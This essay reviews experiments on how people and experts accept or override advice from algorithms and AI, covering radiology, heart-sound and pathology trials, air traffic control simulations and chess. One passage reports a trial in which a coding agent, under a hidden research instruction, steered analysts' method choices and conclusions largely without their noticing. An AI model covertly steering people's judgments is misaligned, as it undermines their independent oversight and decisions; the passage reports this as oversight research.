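Participants who thought the advice came from an algorithm gave it an average weight of 0.45, compared with 0.30 among those who thought it came from other people. A weight of 0.45 means moving 45% of the way from the first guess to the advice, so someone who guessed 143 pounds and was advised 163 would settle on 152. Participants also gave more weight to the algorithm when they forecast the popularity of songs and predicted who would find whom attractive. Other researchers, asked to predict the result of the attraction experiment, expected participants to give more weight to advice from people.

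In another experiment, Logg and colleagues used Dietvorst's airline task and asked 403 people whose estimate should determine their bonus. The algorithm was chosen by 88% of those who could otherwise use another participant's estimate, compared with 66% of those who could otherwise use their own. Confidence in the algorithm was about the same in both groups, so the difference came from people trusting their own estimates more than another participant's.

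These results are compatible with Dietvorst's. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, and people in Dietvorst's experiments who had seen none either preferred the model or were about equally divided. Preferring a machine's advice to another person's doesn't mean trusting it enough. In a follow-up with 671 people, the human advice came from one person chosen at random, and the algorithm's was based on estimates from 314 people. To be as accurate as possible, participants should have given the person's advice a weight of about 0.5 and the algorithm's a weight close to 1. They gave the person's advice 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34, so they underused the algorithm's advice more.

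In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) then looked for a way to make people more willing to use a model they knew to be imperfect. Participants forecast high-school students' percentiles on a mathematics test and could use a model's forecasts instead of their own. The researchers told them that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Some participants could use its forecasts only unchanged, while others could adjust them within limits. The table compares their choices with those of Logg's participants, though the comparison is loose because the tasks differed.

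| Choice | What people knew about the model's errors | Share choosing the model |
|---|---|---|
| Model or another person (Logg and colleagues) | Nothing | 88% |
| Model or themselves (Logg and colleagues) | Nothing | 66% |
| Fixed model or themselves, online (Dietvorst and colleagues) | Average error | 47% |
| Fixed model or themselves, in a laboratory (Dietvorst and colleagues) | Average error | 32% |
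| Adjustable model or themselves, online (Dietvorst and colleagues) | Average error | 70% |
| Adjustable model or themselves, in a laboratory (Dietvorst and colleagues) | Average error | 73–76% |

The size of the permitted adjustment hardly affected how many people chose the model. Online, 71% chose it when they could change each forecast by up to ten percentiles, and 68% did when they could change it by up to two. Those allowed two percentiles moved the forecasts by only 1.3 on average.

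People who could adjust the model made smaller errors than people who couldn't, because more of them chose to use it. The adjustments may not have helped, since earlier research had found that people's changes to a model's forecasts often make them worse. People gave up the power to reject the model entirely in return for the power to change it slightly. A third experiment, with 818 people, suggests that the benefit lasts. Participants who had been free to modify the model in a first round were more likely to choose it for a second, even after learning how they had done.

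This remedy suits forecasts because people can adjust a number by two points. Many plans don't allow such small changes. A commander who moves one unit in a coordinated attack may ruin the rest of the plan, and a supervisor who lets a balloon make only half of a zig-zag has made a large change.

### Experts and people who feel like experts

Logg and colleagues also gave four questions to 70 US national security professionals and 301 members of the public. One was the photograph question again, and the others were about the probability of events, such as Britain formally beginning to leave the European Union before July 2017. The public again gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to the same advice from people, while the professionals gave little weight to either.

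The professionals therefore discounted advice in general, not algorithms in particular, and this made their forecasts less accurate. The two groups were about equally accurate when the advice came from people, but the public was more accurate than the professionals when it came from an algorithm.

That last result rests on only three forecasts, and in one of them the advice was poor. It gave a 12% chance that a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyberattack by the end of 2016, and one did so on 29 December. Anyone who ignored that advice and gave a higher estimate was more accurate as a result. The professionals' reluctance to follow advice might have looked better or worse with a different set of events.

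In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tried giving confident people less advice. They analyzed the choices of 455 people who each made eight personal finance decisions, such as how to invest or which credit card to take. Each question had four or five options, two of them good. Participants chose one, saw the AI's response and could then change their answer. One group always received advice, while the other saw "No advice available" on two of the middle four questions. The AI's advice was always sound, and participants never learned whether their answers were right.

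On the last two questions, both groups got advice every time. Among the 115 participants who rated their own financial skill highest, 38.2% of those with the constant adviser switched to the AI's choice, compared with 53.3% of those whose adviser had sometimes stayed silent earlier. Among everyone else, selective advice seemed to reduce acceptance slightly, to 68.1% compared with 73.4% under constant advice. This reduction could easily be due to chance, but the difference in effect between the two kinds of participant was statistically clear.

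Participants' self-rated skill predicted how they responded to the silences, but the accuracy of their first answers did not.

The silences appear to have prevented a decline in acceptance. On questions that self-rated experts had initially got wrong, acceptance under constant advice fell from 57% early in the session to 41% later. Under selective advice, it rose from 61% to 67%. The fall under constant advice, taken alone, could be due to chance, but the later gap between the groups probably isn't. If the decline is real, false vetoes can become more common even when the machine makes no mistakes and the supervisor sees no results. This differs from how people came to reject good advice in Dietvorst's experiments.

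Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the effect to mental effort. Self-rated experts found the decisions less demanding with the selective adviser than under constant advice (2.1 versus 2.6 on a five-point scale). But the researchers estimate that this reduction in effort raised acceptance by only about 2.3 percentage points, which leaves most of the 15-point difference unexplained.

Silence may also have helped only because it replaced pointless contradiction, which confident people may have tired of. On two questions where the selective adviser would have been silent, the constant adviser recommended a particular good option whatever the participant had chosen, so it often advised swapping one good answer for another. However, the researchers found no sign that people who met more disagreements became less willing to accept advice, which counts against this explanation.

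### Whether the team beats its better member

If people reject good advice and accept bad advice, the override condition implies that their final say should help when the machine is weak and hurt when it is strong. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, the largest synthesis of experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found that pattern. They searched more than 5,000 papers and found 106 experiments, with 370 separate results, that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together.

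They compared results using Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations and so puts experiments with different scoring systems on the same scale. A negative value here means the combination did worse.

| Comparison | Average *g* |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, when the AI was better alone | −0.54 |
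| The same, when people were better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, in tasks that required a choice between options | −0.27 |
| The same, in tasks that required creating something | +0.19 |

The first two rows show how the same experiment can count as a success or a failure. AI usually helped people do better than they would have alone, but on average the stronger of the two would have done better still working alone. The gain in creative tasks could be due to chance, since it is based on only 34 results, but results were clearly better for creative tasks than for choices.

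One experiment in the collection shows the importance of relative skill because it kept the interface the same across tasks and the AI's accuracy at 73%. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and people with the AI 69%, four points below the AI alone. On identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%, better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. When they do override it, their own answers are also more likely to be right.

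People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. Showing them the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer, two popular remedies, made no significant difference on average. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the work to the person and the AI in advance, and they produced too few results to show whether this helped.

Almost all of the variation between results came from real differences between the experiments rather than from chance, so the average of −0.23 is a poor prediction for any particular workplace. Researchers also chose these tasks partly because they suited a laboratory, and nearly all of the results concern choices from a fixed list or open-ended creation.

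The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, before any of today's leading AI models existed. More recent experiments fit the same pattern. In ChatBench, workers with the final say did worse than GPT-4o alone but about as well as the weaker Llama model, and the car buyers would have done better by accepting every verdict. As AI systems improve, they will outperform people at more tasks. Unless people get better at choosing when to override them, we should expect giving humans the final say to reduce accuracy more often.

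### A strange source or a strange answer

Most of these experiments used ordinary advice. Logg and colleagues gave everyone the same unremarkable weight estimate for an ordinary-looking man and changed only the label saying where it came from. This design isolates how people feel about the source, but it cannot show any effect of the answer itself. Dietvorst's participants decided whether to rely on the model before they saw the forecasts they were betting on, so they could not have rejected a forecast for looking wrong. The finance AI recommended options that were already on the participants' screens and followed established financial principles.

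Low acceptance in such tasks shows that people distrust a machine, overrate themselves or don't want to bother with advice. It is much weaker evidence about Loon's engineers, who relied on their software every day and stopped it when it did something they had never seen.

Beck and colleagues came closer to that situation by accident. One of their correct figures looked wrong to anyone who didn't know that companies can report emissions from purchased electricity in two ways, based on either the local grid or the contracts they have signed. Without this specialist knowledge, workers apparently could not tell the correct figure from a mistake. 79% of them rejected it, almost as high a share as the 82% who caught errors such as a mistyped digit.

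That was a single table, and the experiment was not designed to compare familiar and unfamiliar answers. A proper test would keep the machine's accuracy and reputation the same and vary only how closely its solution resembled the supervisor's own. Researchers have done this with air traffic controllers.

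## Experiments with doctors and other experts

Doctors have professional methods learned over years of training, which most participants in the laboratory experiments lacked. Those methods should help doctors spot bad advice from a machine, but they also give doctors more reason to reject good advice that doesn't fit them.

### Good advice that experts discarded

In a randomized trial that Goh and colleagues published in 2024, physicians with access to GPT-4 diagnosed cases little better than physicians without it, while the model scored higher working alone. GPT-4 is now an old model, and doctors who used a stronger one in the same way would lose more of the potential benefit. The trial doesn't show exactly how the physicians lost the benefit. They may have rejected correct diagnoses, asked the model poor questions or not consulted it at all, and a total score doesn't separate these.

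Radiology has less ambiguity, since the AI reads the image itself and nobody has to phrase a question. Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and colleagues ran a study with hundreds of radiologists. The AI did better than about three-quarters of them, yet radiologists who saw its predictions did no better on average than those who didn't. Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* summarizes a discussion in which Moehring explained why.

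The radiologists' assessments shifted towards the AI's predictions, but they gave those predictions too little weight compared with their own judgment. They also overlooked that their judgment and the AI's predictions were often based on the same evidence, which is the correlation neglect that Kong and colleagues modelled.

These two mistakes may not cancel out, even though one gives the AI too little influence and the other too much. Suppose a radiologist thinks at first that disease and health are equally likely, then sees a faint shadow and puts the odds of disease at 3 to 1. The AI, which reads such shadows better, puts the odds at only 3 to 2 from the same shadow alone. The radiologist should lower their estimate from 75% towards the AI's 60%. If they instead treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, they multiply the odds and go up to 82%. If they also give that evidence only half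 weight, they still go up to 79%, because they count the AI's lower estimate as further support for disease.

This fits Moehring's report that double counting made radiologists worse when the AI was uncertain. Since access to the AI made no difference on average, the radiologists must have gained something when it was confident. Double counting was a minor issue for the online workers in ChatBench, whose evidence hardly overlapped with the AI's. It seems to matter more for specialists who read the same image as the AI.

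Moehring suggests letting the AI decide alone when it is very confident and saving radiologists' attention for harder cases. This would stop radiologists from wrongly overriding the AI's confident decisions, but it would also remove the only check on those decisions, so it depends on the AI's confidence being reliable. Moehring also suggests that a slightly weaker AI could help radiologists more if it were trained on information they don't already have.

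### Bad advice that experts kept

Experts accepted bad machine advice long before language models existed. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites a 2004 study in which experienced physicians failed to overrule wrong advice about mammograms in 33% to 48% of cases.

AI errors can mislead even doctors trained to use AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a trial in which such doctors could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's suggestions. According to AI-Rx, a medical newsletter, they diagnosed six cases, and for half of the doctors the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions. Those doctors averaged 73.3% accuracy, compared with 84.9% for doctors who saw only sound suggestions. If the planted errors lowered accuracy only in the cases where they appeared, they lowered it by about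 23 percentage points in those cases.

The trial gave one group good AI advice and the other bad AI advice, so it can't show whether either group would have done better without AI. It therefore doesn't support the newsletter's claim that exposure to AI caused the loss.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) gave 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students AI advice that got worse during the session. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of the AI's verdicts. The researchers told participants that the AI was 96% accurate, but had edited its verdicts so that 90% were correct in the first block of ten sounds, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the last.

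In the first block of the session, participants' final answers were 81% correct, while accepting every verdict would have given 90%. This implies a false veto rate of between 10% and 21%, depending on how they handled the one wrong verdict. In the last block, the same participants were 58% correct. Every verdict in that block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so their catch rate was also 58%, and they accepted the other 42% of the wrong verdicts.

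In the second and third blocks, participants were more accurate than the AI, so their overrides reduced errors. Half of them also gave an answer before seeing each AI verdict, and from the second block onwards these unaided answers were more accurate than their final ones. A hospital that had physicians supervise this AI would have made fewer errors than the AI alone but more than physicians without it.

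Few of the 48 participants noticed that anything had changed. Six mentioned declining reliability unprompted, and 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) likewise found that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

Accepting the verdicts was more reasonable than it looks, given what participants had been told. The table below assumes a physician who would judge 75% of the sounds correctly without the AI and whose errors are independent of the AI's.

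| AI's accuracy | Expected disagreements in ten sounds | Share of disagreements in which the AI is right |
|---|---|---|
| 96% (as described to participants) | 2.7 | 89% |
| 90% (first block) | 3.0 | 75% |
| 60% (second block) | 4.5 | 33% |
| 50% (third block) | 5.0 | 25% |
| 0% (last block) | 7.5 | 0% |

This physician should side with the AI in every disagreement when it is right 96% of the time, but should trust their own judgment once its accuracy drops to 60%. The only warning of the drop is that disagreements become more frequent. A rise from 3 to 4.5 disagreements in ten sounds is too small to notice, because chance alone could produce it. A rise to 7.5 would have given a physician who kept count good reason to think the machine was broken.

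*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower figure for accepted errors. In the study, 28 pathology experts, just over half of whom had more than 15 years of experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later they did it again with an AI's estimates in front of them. The AI was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. An answer counted as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, the level needed for one type of DNA test.

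In 38 of the 560 answers given with the AI, or 7%, an expert who had been right the first time followed wrong advice and switched to a wrong answer. In another 29, correct advice led an expert to correct a mistake. The 7% is a share of all answers, including those where the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong. The mammogram figures are shares of only the cases where the advice was wrong, so the pathologists were not necessarily better at resisting wrong advice. Some of the 38 answers might also have changed without the AI, since two weeks passed between the two rounds and no group repeated the task unaided.

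With the AI's help, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had no time limit, even though wrong advice moved more answers to the wrong side of the 25% line than correct advice moved to the right side. The experts gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own, 0.44 against 0.55, which helps explain both results. An expert who first said 40% and then saw an AI estimate of 20% would settle on roughly 30%, about halfway to the AI's estimate but still above the 25% line. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that the experts were generally reluctant to accept advice that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not it was correct.

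Half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The experts relied more on the AI under this pressure, but they made errors by following it equally often with and without the countdown, 19 times in 280 each. These errors averaged 27.8 percentage points from the truth with the countdown and 19.4 without it, although 19 cases are too few to be sure of the difference.

### Following advice when there is no right answer

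Experts seem to follow AI readily when choosing between methods that are all defensible, which is much of their work. Such choices have no single correct answer, unlike the classification of heart sounds or tumour cells. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, published by the AI company Anthropic in October 2026, reports a randomized trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something has had. The participants worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to judge whether a fictional farming cooperative should extend an advisory service to all its farms or end it.

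The analysts faced four choices of method, some of which Turner lists in *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026). They could measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost. They could compare the levels that farms reached, adjusting for other differences, or compare how much each group of farms changed over time. For each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, without the analysts' knowledge. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had a hidden instruction to argue for its side honestly, leave the data unchanged and give way if the data clearly supported the other option.

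The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. If they had ignored it, they would have matched it 50% of the time by chance. The 86% rate is what we would expect if the coin determined 72% of the choices and the analysts split evenly on the rest. KIberblick points out that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started, but an effect this large is unlikely to depend on that.

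The agent also had a randomly assigned view on the final recommendation. The share of analysts choosing an option was 17 percentage points higher when the agent favoured it, a difference that could be due to chance. However, the agent's favoured methods alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common one. This exploratory analysis is weaker evidence, but it suggests that the agent influenced the conclusion mostly through the steps leading up to it.

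This is deference, but not automation bias in the strict sense. When both options are defensible, nobody can sort the agent's proposals into right and wrong, so there is no accuracy to compare the analysts' reliance with, and no catch rate or false veto rate. An analyst who thinks both measures of yield are fine loses nothing by accepting the agent's suggestion. Herdagdelen and colleagues also distinguish deference from automation bias, and leave open whether participants were persuaded or just went along.

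The agent also did much of the work well. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) that serious flaws in method or code affected 55% of analyses done without the agent and 6% of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. Seeing the agent write sound code is a fair reason to trust its code, but a much weaker reason to let it decide whether a cooperative should care about land or money.

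The harm comes when someone treats the analyst's approval as a second opinion. If many teams use the same model, and its recommendations lean the same way for all of them, their agreement will look like expert consensus even though it largely reflects one model's tendency. The analysts' explanations would not reveal this. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

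As in most of the laboratory experiments, the advice was ordinary. The analysts would have recognized both methods in each pair, so the trial didn't test whether they would accept an unfamiliar one.

### Making the expert judge first

A popular remedy is to have experts give their own judgment before seeing the machine's, in the hope that they will then use its advice to revise that judgment. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which means making people think a case through instead of approving whatever appears on the screen. A 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that such measures can reduce over-reliance on AI.

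Judging each sound before seeing the AI's verdict didn't help participants in the heart-sound study, and it may have done harm. The 24 who judged first were 52% correct in the last block, compared with 65% for the 24 who saw the verdict before hearing the recording. Random guessing would have scored 50%. The two groups' scores changed differently over the four blocks by more than chance would explain, but individual scores varied so widely that the gap in the last block alone could be due to chance.

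In the last block, the pictures of each heartbeat also came from a different recording than the sound, which the researchers meant as an extra sign that the system was broken. This mismatch doesn't seem to explain the poor result, because participants' unaided answers were not significantly worse in that block than in earlier ones. Their answers got worse after they saw the AI's verdict.

Schlicker and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. As the AI got worse, participants who judged first became less confident in their unaided answers, although these were as accurate as before. Their confidence also fell sooner than their trust in the AI. The participants may have taken each disagreement as a sign of their own mistake, as anyone should who believes the AI is right 96% of the time. Judging first makes every disagreement plain, which can undermine experts' confidence if they are wrong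 about which side is unreliable.

The causal-inference trial supports the same conclusion. Analysts who had taken a side before the agent gave its view were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent argued for the other side than if it agreed with them. The researchers still suggest that agents could ask for the user's view first, or present the best case for both options. On this evidence, the second idea looks better to me because it gives the expert something new to weigh.

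Asking physicians for a first judgment also creates a record. If a hospital pooled the first answers of 24 physicians who each heard ten sounds, and they were as accurate as the table above assumes, it would expect about 72 disagreements with an AI that was right 90% of the time and 108 with one that was right 60% of the time. The hospital could see that change even though no single physician could. Schlicker and colleagues similarly recommend that these systems be monitored by hospitals and developers, who can track shifts across many patients.

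### Which error appears

Checking the AI's output is the best protection, because it can expose bad advice without making the expert suspicious of good advice. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) describes 20 professionals who took the same data-science hiring test with the same AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. The more expert participants tended to break the task into parts and examine the agent's output, and so finished less of the test.

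People may stop checking as machines improve. Someone who inspects 100 outputs will find ten errors if the machine is right 90% of the time, but only one if it is right 99% of the time. Gérard Cachon, who took part in the Wharton discussion with Moehring, argues that employers must therefore pay more to motivate careful inspection as AI gets better. Quicker inspection would help by reducing the time it takes to find each error.

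When checking is hard, experts must choose between trusting their own impression and trusting the machine's reputation. The radiologists tended to trust their own impression. The heart-sound participants had less expertise to draw on, as nearly half had no professional experience and, on average, they rated their skill at listening to hearts as middling. The more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, but this would have reduced the influence of its good advice as well as its bad. In the heart-sound study, neither experience nor self-rated skill changed the results.

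A fluent argument gives the expert another reason to accept the advice. It can also replace a check, because reading a good case for an answer feels like examining the answer. The analysts tended to repeat the agent's arguments, which suggests that the arguments had some effect. However, none of these trials varied the quality of the argument while keeping the advice the same. The heart-sound participants also accepted 42% of the wrong verdicts in the last block without any argument, when the verdict was just "normal" or "abnormal".

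Committing to an answer first matters most when the expert is confident in it. The pathologists mostly stayed on their original side of the 25% line, whereas the heart-sound participants wrote down an answer and then abandoned it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, a 2026 review, describes how a firm first impression can lead clinicians to reject a correct output or to accept a wrong one that matches the impression. The second error is harder to prevent because a doctor who already agrees with the machine has no reason to look again.

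## Simulator studies in which the machine solves the problem differently

An air traffic controller's main job is to keep aircraft apart. In the airspace between airports, this means at least 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. When two aircraft are on course to come closer than that, the controller must change the heading, speed or height of one or both.

Suppose two aircraft at the same altitude are approaching the same point at right angles. The controller can turn either one to pass behind the other. Sending one in front, slowing one down, or giving each a smaller turn may also work. All of these can be equally safe. The shortest detour isn't always the best, because a controller handling a dozen other aircraft may prefer a longer one that needs less attention.

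This makes the task useful for studying unfamiliar decisions, because researchers can offer a controller a solution that is as safe as the controller's own but looks different.

### Controllers' own solutions in disguise

Earlier software for resolving conflicts had done poorly, partly because controllers wouldn't accept its advice. Researchers on a European project called MUFASA suspected that the software's methods were too unlike the controllers' own. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) gives the fullest account of how they tested this.

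Sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland, with an average of two and a half years' experience, first resolved conflicts by hand. Each run lasted two minutes and contained one planned conflict among other traffic. All the aircraft flew at the same altitude, so controllers could use only turns and speed changes. The researchers showed each of four basic conflicts four times, rotating the map and renaming the exit points so that the controllers would not recognize the repeats.

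The researchers then spent two weeks turning the recordings into advice. When the controllers returned, they worked through the same conflicts with help from what they believed was an automated assistant. Half of its suggestions were replays of the controller's own solution. The other half were a colleague's solution, which also kept the aircraft apart but moved a different aircraft or moved the same one differently. Controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject each suggestion. They knew the advice would always resolve the conflict, though not necessarily in the best way, and the researchers encouraged them to look for solutions they preferred. Afterwards, controllers reported that they hadn't recognized their own solutions.

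| Source of the advice | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Controller's own earlier solution | 192 (75.0%) | 64 (25.0%) |
| A colleague's different solution | 145 (56.6%) | 111 (43.4%) |

Controllers also responded faster to their own solutions, averaging 4.9 seconds compared with 5.9 for their colleagues'. The supposed machine had the same reputation in both conditions and all of its advice was safe, so the gap of 18 percentage points in rejection rates is the best estimate we have of the effect of unfamiliarity itself. But controllers rejected a quarter of the advice even when it was their own. If they would have rejected colleagues' solutions at that rate anyway, unfamiliarity explains fewer than half of the 111 rejections.

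Part of the gap may also reflect differences in the quality of the advice. Suppose 12 of the 16 controllers solve a conflict one way and four another. The 12 would then receive the minority's solution as their unfamiliar advice, and only four would receive the majority's. If the majority's solution is more efficient, the unfamiliar advice will be worse on average. Westin acknowledges that in all four conflicts the geometry favoured some solutions over others, for example by allowing a shorter detour. Some of the colleagues' solutions were therefore safe but perhaps worse than the controller's own, in which case rejecting them was not a mistake.

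Traffic level seemed to affect acceptance about as much as whose solution the controllers saw. They accepted 74.6% of suggestions in heavy traffic and 57.0% in light traffic, possibly because they had less time to evaluate suggestions when traffic was heavy. But the heavy and light runs used different conflicts, which may explain some of the difference.

The experiment could not measure the controllers' catch rate because the assistant never gave unsafe advice, so a controller who accepted everything would have looked ideal. False vetoes also did little harm. A controller who rejected one safe solution could usually find another, since nobody was trying to bring the aircraft together. The override condition's *s*, the chance that a replacement works when the vetoed decision was right, was therefore probably close to 1. It could be much lower against an opponent who had prepared for the controller's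 usual solution.

### Why controllers rejected themselves

Controllers might have rejected their own solutions because they distrusted machines, disliked advice from anyone, didn't understand the display, or didn't solve the same conflict the same way each time. Westin, Borst and Hilburn investigated why with 14 Swedish controllers in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (2015). Each controller solved a right-angle conflict four times by hand and later received advice based on their own solutions or a colleague's.

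In the test of distrust, the researchers told five experienced controllers that the advice came from another controller in one session and from automation in the other. The controllers rejected only one of 20 suggestions, which was too few rejections to compare the two sessions. Some admitted to accepting advice they disagreed with, and one of these explained that they "had no reason to distrust" the suggestions. The 95% acceptance rate may therefore reflect the controllers' willingness to go along with the exercise more than their opinion of the solutions.

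The other nine participants, all trainees, accepted 14 of 18 suggestions based on their own solutions and 12 of 18 based on a colleague's. The difference is in the same direction as in MUFASA, but it is only two suggestions and could easily be due to chance.

When the 14 controllers produced solutions by hand, seven always turned one aircraft behind the other, four always turned one in front, and three did each twice. But only three always turned the same aircraft to the right. Most controllers had a consistent principle but applied it differently from one attempt to the next.

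A replay of one earlier solution may therefore not match what the controller wants to do today. This mismatch could explain many of the 64 rejections in MUFASA, even if controllers had no dislike of machines. It also suggests that the 18-point gap understates the effect of a truly unfamiliar method, since some of the "familiar" advice wasn't familiar and some of the colleagues' solutions may have followed the controller's own principle.

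Westin and colleagues propose that a new system should begin by solving problems as its operator would, then gradually introduce better solutions as trust develops. They haven't tested this. The problem is that a controller who sees the system copy their habits learns nothing about how good its other solutions are. Westin warns that such familiarity can raise trust regardless of how well the system performs.

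### Personal, group and optimized advice

A later project, MAHALO, replaced the recordings with advice from working models. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues report results from 32 of the project's 34 participants, 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden. These controllers were far more experienced than the Shannon group, averaging 21 and 16.5 years respectively.

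Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand, made up of six conflicts repeated six times. Four to six weeks later, they supervised an AI agent that handled routine traffic and proposed turns to resolve conflicts. It gave three kinds of advice:

- Personal advice followed the controller's own habits. Six solutions per conflict were too few to train a reliable model of each person, so the researchers constructed this advice from patterns they found in the solutions.
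- Group advice came from a model trained on many controllers' solutions.
- Optimized advice came from a model that used no controllers' solutions and learned to keep aircraft apart with as little deviation from their routes as possible.

Controllers could accept the advice, change the heading by a few degrees or make a larger change. Only the Swedish group could reject it outright. Each controller saw the same two conflicts nine times, once for each combination of the three kinds of advice and three levels of explanation.

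The table shows how much controllers said they agreed with the optimized advice, and how far apart the advice was meant to keep the aircraft at their closest point.

| Conflict | Intended gap (nautical miles) | Agreement with optimized advice |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, first | 6.6 | Higher than with personal or group advice |
| Italy, second | 7.7 | No clear overall difference |
| Sweden, first | 10.7 | Higher than with group advice, similar to personal |
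| Sweden, second | 10.5 | Lower than with personal or group advice |

The results look contradictory partly because the labels are misleading. On the first Italian conflict, controllers said that the optimized advice was closer to what they would have done than the personal advice was. Most controllers had varied their solutions during the manual runs, so the "personal" advice often didn't represent how they worked. The Italian result therefore doesn't show experts accepting an unfamiliar method. In all three conflicts where agreement clearly differed, controllers tended to agree most with the advice that they rated as most like their own solutions.

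That pattern fits MUFASA, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because controllers rated agreement and similarity at the same time, and people may describe any solution they like as similar to their own. In the 2015 study, controllers rated the same solutions as more like their own when they thought a human, rather than a machine, had produced them.

The "optimized" advice also differed between the two countries. The Italian version proposed small turns early and left a fairly tight gap between aircraft. The Swedish version waited longer and aimed for a gap of more than twice the required 5 miles. Swedish controllers tended to reduce that gap on the second conflict, and they may have been right to. The researchers compared how controllers responded to the advice, not whose solution was better for the traffic, so calling these changes false vetoes would assume that the model was right.

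### How an explanation can expose a disagreement

One might expect people to accept strange advice if they understood it. *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control* uses two labels to describe this idea. It calls a system "Stupid AI" if it behaves strangely for reasons the controller can't see, and "Peculiar AI" if its strange behaviour makes sense to the controller. A good explanation should turn "Stupid AI" into "Peculiar AI".

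MAHALO's lowest level of explanation was a line showing the proposed heading. The middle level added a diagram of the headings that would lead to a conflict, and the highest added a written explanation that included the system's target gap. More explanation did not raise acceptance or agreement overall, and if anything the results pointed the other way. On the second Italian conflict, agreement with group advice rose as the explanation became fuller, but agreement with personal and optimized advice fell.

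Suppose a controller likes to leave 9 miles between aircraft and the system aims for 6.6. A line on the screen shows a turn of about 15 degrees, which looks reasonable, and the controller accepts it. If a message gives the intended gap, the controller sees that it is 2.4 miles smaller than they like. They understand the advice better but now have a specific reason to change it.

Westin and colleagues looked for this effect by splitting controllers into two halves according to how close their usual gap was to the one in the optimized advice. On the second Italian conflict, with the fullest explanation, the half whose usual gap was closer typically left the gap unchanged, while the other half typically changed it by about 2.6 miles.

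This was one of 84 comparisons, covering seven measures, three levels of explanation and four conflicts. About four of the 84 would be statistically significant by chance. Eleven were significant, and in ten of those the controllers with closer preferences responded more favourably. The pattern is probably real, but any single result could be due to chance.

The explanation showed what the system was aiming for, but not why a smaller gap would be better. A controller who prefers 9 miles can't tell from 6.6 miles alone whether the machine has found a saving or made a poor choice. Westin and colleagues recommend that future systems explain why their solution is better than the one the operator would have chosen. They also argue that explanations should help people make an informed decision, whether they accept the solution or reject it.

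A clearer display does not necessarily change decisions either. The Swedish trainees used two versions of a diagram of safe headings and speeds, one of which showed more at a glance. They said that version made the reasoning behind a solution much easier to understand, but they accepted advice equally often with both.

### Familiar solutions that hide better ones

Air traffic conflicts rarely have one best solution, so these studies can't show whether experts' habits make them miss a better solution. Chess problems can show this, because a checkmate in three moves is better than one in five. Psychologists use the German word *Einstellung*, or mental set, for the tendency of a known solution to keep people from finding a better one.

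Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, in *Inflexibility of Experts*, showed strong chess players a position they could win with the "smothered mate", a five-move sequence that every serious player learns, or with a less familiar three-move sequence. The researchers asked for the shortest win and set no time limit. Players who missed the three-move win then saw almost the same position, with one bishop moved so that the smothered mate no longer worked. Weaker players saw only this second version.

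| Players | Found the shorter win when both existed | Found it when the familiar win was gone |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 100% | Not needed |
| International Masters | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Masters | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | Not tested | 63% |
| Class B | Not tested | 13% |
| Class C (average players) | Not tested | 0% |

All the strong players could find the three-move win, but most of those below grandmaster level missed it when a familiar alternative was also available. Masters who had both solutions available did about as well as Class B players who had only the three-move win. That is a drop of three standard deviations in playing strength, a gap at which the stronger player would normally almost never lose. Bilalić and colleagues found a similar effect in four other positions, where they asked only for the best move.

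After noticing the smothered mate, the players said they would search for something shorter, but gave up after a few seconds. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, by Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, summarizes a separate experiment in which researchers tracked the eyes of Candidate Masters. These players believed they were searching for alternatives, but they kept looking at the squares involved in the solution they already had. A supervisor who says "I considered other options" may also sincerely believe it and be mistaken.

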